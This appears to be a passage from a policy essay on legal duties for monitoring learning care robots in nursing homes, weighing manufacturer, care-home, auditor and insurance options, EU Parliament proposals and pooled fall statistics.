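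Even basic ethical standards are disputed. The Parliament committee's proposed code for robotics engineers includes the principles that robots should act in people's best interests and that people should be free from coercion. These principles conflict when a resident refuses exercise that would prevent a fall. The British standard BS 8611, a guide to ethical design, lists hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction, but designers still have to decide how much deception is acceptable.

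The law can leave some of these disputes to each home and require it to ask the resident or her representative, record the decision and check whether the robot follows it. The drawback is that two homes could make different decisions about similar residents, and an inspector would have to accept both. A few minimum rules should still apply everywhere. For example, a resident must be able to make the robot leave, and no robot should film her undressing without her consent.

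Some kinds of monitoring do not deserve support. A recorder in every bedroom would intrude on residents more than many robots do, and a tired nurse will miss alarms even if the law clearly makes her responsible for them. A law that requires monitoring should therefore limit what care homes record and require them to give the responsible person time to do the work.

### Freezing the robot instead

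The simplest way to prevent a robot from learning bad habits is to turn off its learning. But a reminder robot that cannot learn and gives only gentle reminders leads to about three fewer exercise sessions a day than one that learns but is not allowed to insist with the six residents who become distressed.

But the home could get most of these benefits without letting the robot learn. A nurse could ask each resident which kind of reminder she prefers and set the robot accordingly. For a robot with two or three possible actions, this objection is largely right, and letting it learn may not be worth the work of monitoring it.

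The objection is weaker for robots whose users change quickly. A stroke patient gets stronger from week to week, and an exoskeleton that never adapts would push as hard in the sixth week as in the first. A therapist could adjust a few settings by hand, but could hardly adjust the force at every phase of every step.

Freezing also does not prevent drift caused by new residents or by security updates, which manufacturers still have to install. A frozen robot therefore needs a check when the residents or the software change, but not continuous statistical tests. The law could let care homes choose between freezing a robot, with fewer checks, and letting it learn under full monitoring. A home that could not afford full monitoring could still use a frozen robot.

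### Who should have the duty?

| Design | What it would add in the nursing home | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's duty | Every robot comes with a log, saved versions and stated limits on what it may learn | The manufacturer does not see the residents |
| Deployer's duty | Nurses measure distress where it occurs | The home judges itself, and small homes lack time and skills |
| Independent auditor | Somebody with no stake in the result checks the records and watches some reminders | Visits are rare and cost money |
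| Ethics committee | Several people decide whether the robot may insist with a resident who can no longer say | It hears only the cases that somebody brings |
| Incident reporting | An authority learns of serious harm in many homes | Staff must first recognise the harm as an incident |
| Condition of public payment | The home receives money for monitoring and loses it if it stops | Privately funded care falls outside it |

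The Parliament committee proposed several of these in some form. It wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that records every operation and the logic behind the robot's decisions. It suggested a register of such robots, and an agency with technical and ethical experts to monitor how people use robots across sectors. It also called urgently for robot ethics committees in hospitals and other care institutions. The full European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017, but it could only ask the European Commission to propose a law.

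The ethics committees were meant for "unusual, complicated ethical problems" affecting patients. A robot that upsets six people every morning may not be unusual or complicated. The committee would probably never hear about it unless a nurse had already noticed the pattern or a statistical alarm had already flagged it.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In most of the missed cases, staff did not think the event needed reporting. If staff overlook infections and medication errors, they are unlikely to report that a resident was upset for ten minutes.

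The Parliament committee also proposed compulsory insurance, with a fund for cases that no policy covers. An insurer could offer a lower premium in return for monitoring, and would have a financial reason to check that the home did it. But insurers pay only for damage that the law recognises, and the law usually doesn't recognise brief distress. The committee also suggested that a robot's trainer should bear more responsibility the longer the training lasts, but it distinguished trained skills from those the robot acquires by itself. In the nursing home, the residents train the robot by getting up or staying in their chairs, and nobody would want to make them liable. The manufacturer that chose the reward and the home that switched learning on are much better candidates for liability.

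The easiest first step is probably to make monitoring a condition of public payment. Winfield and Jirotka note that governments can spread a standard through a whole supply chain by requiring it in procurement contracts, without new regulation. A care insurer could pay a home for the 115 hours and require the results in return. This would also ease the cost problem, which a legal duty alone would make worse. But it would not protect residents who pay for their own care, so a general duty would still be necessary.

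The general duty should fall on both the manufacturer and the care home. The manufacturer should have to supply the log and state what the robot can learn, because nobody else can. The home should have to measure the effects on residents and act on them, because only its staff see them every day. An outside auditor could check a random sample of homes each year, which would cost less than visiting them all and still give every home a reason to keep honest records.

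### A duty that tests itself

The legal scholar Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and several colleagues have argued that regulators should learn from practice when making rules for robots. Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg (2018), in *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot*, note the lack of a "backstep mechanism", their term for a way to coordinate robot developers and rule-makers. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019) propose collecting impact assessments in shared data repositories and using them as evidence for policy. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, warn that technology is increasingly outpacing policymaking.

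Shared data could reveal harm that no single home can detect. Suppose again that one in every 1,000 insistent reminders causes a fall. Nursing-home residents fall about 1.5 times a year, so a home with 30 residents expects about 45 falls. The insistent robot adds about ten, but chance would produce a total that high roughly one year in 12. Forty such homes together would have about 185 falls in a month instead of 150, which would happen by chance only about one time in 300. These figures assume that falls are independent and that the normal rate is known, but pooling still has a large advantage. An authority could restrict insistent reminders in every home after one month, while a single home might still be unsure after a year.

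The proposal for shared repositories also suggests a way to test the weakest premise, that monitoring would catch enough harm. Lawmakers could introduce the duty for a limited period, with a randomly chosen half of the homes starting in the first year and the rest in the second. Outside observers would record distress, falls and exercise in the same way in both groups from the beginning. If residents in the homes that started first are no better off after a year, the duty should lapse before the other homes have to start.
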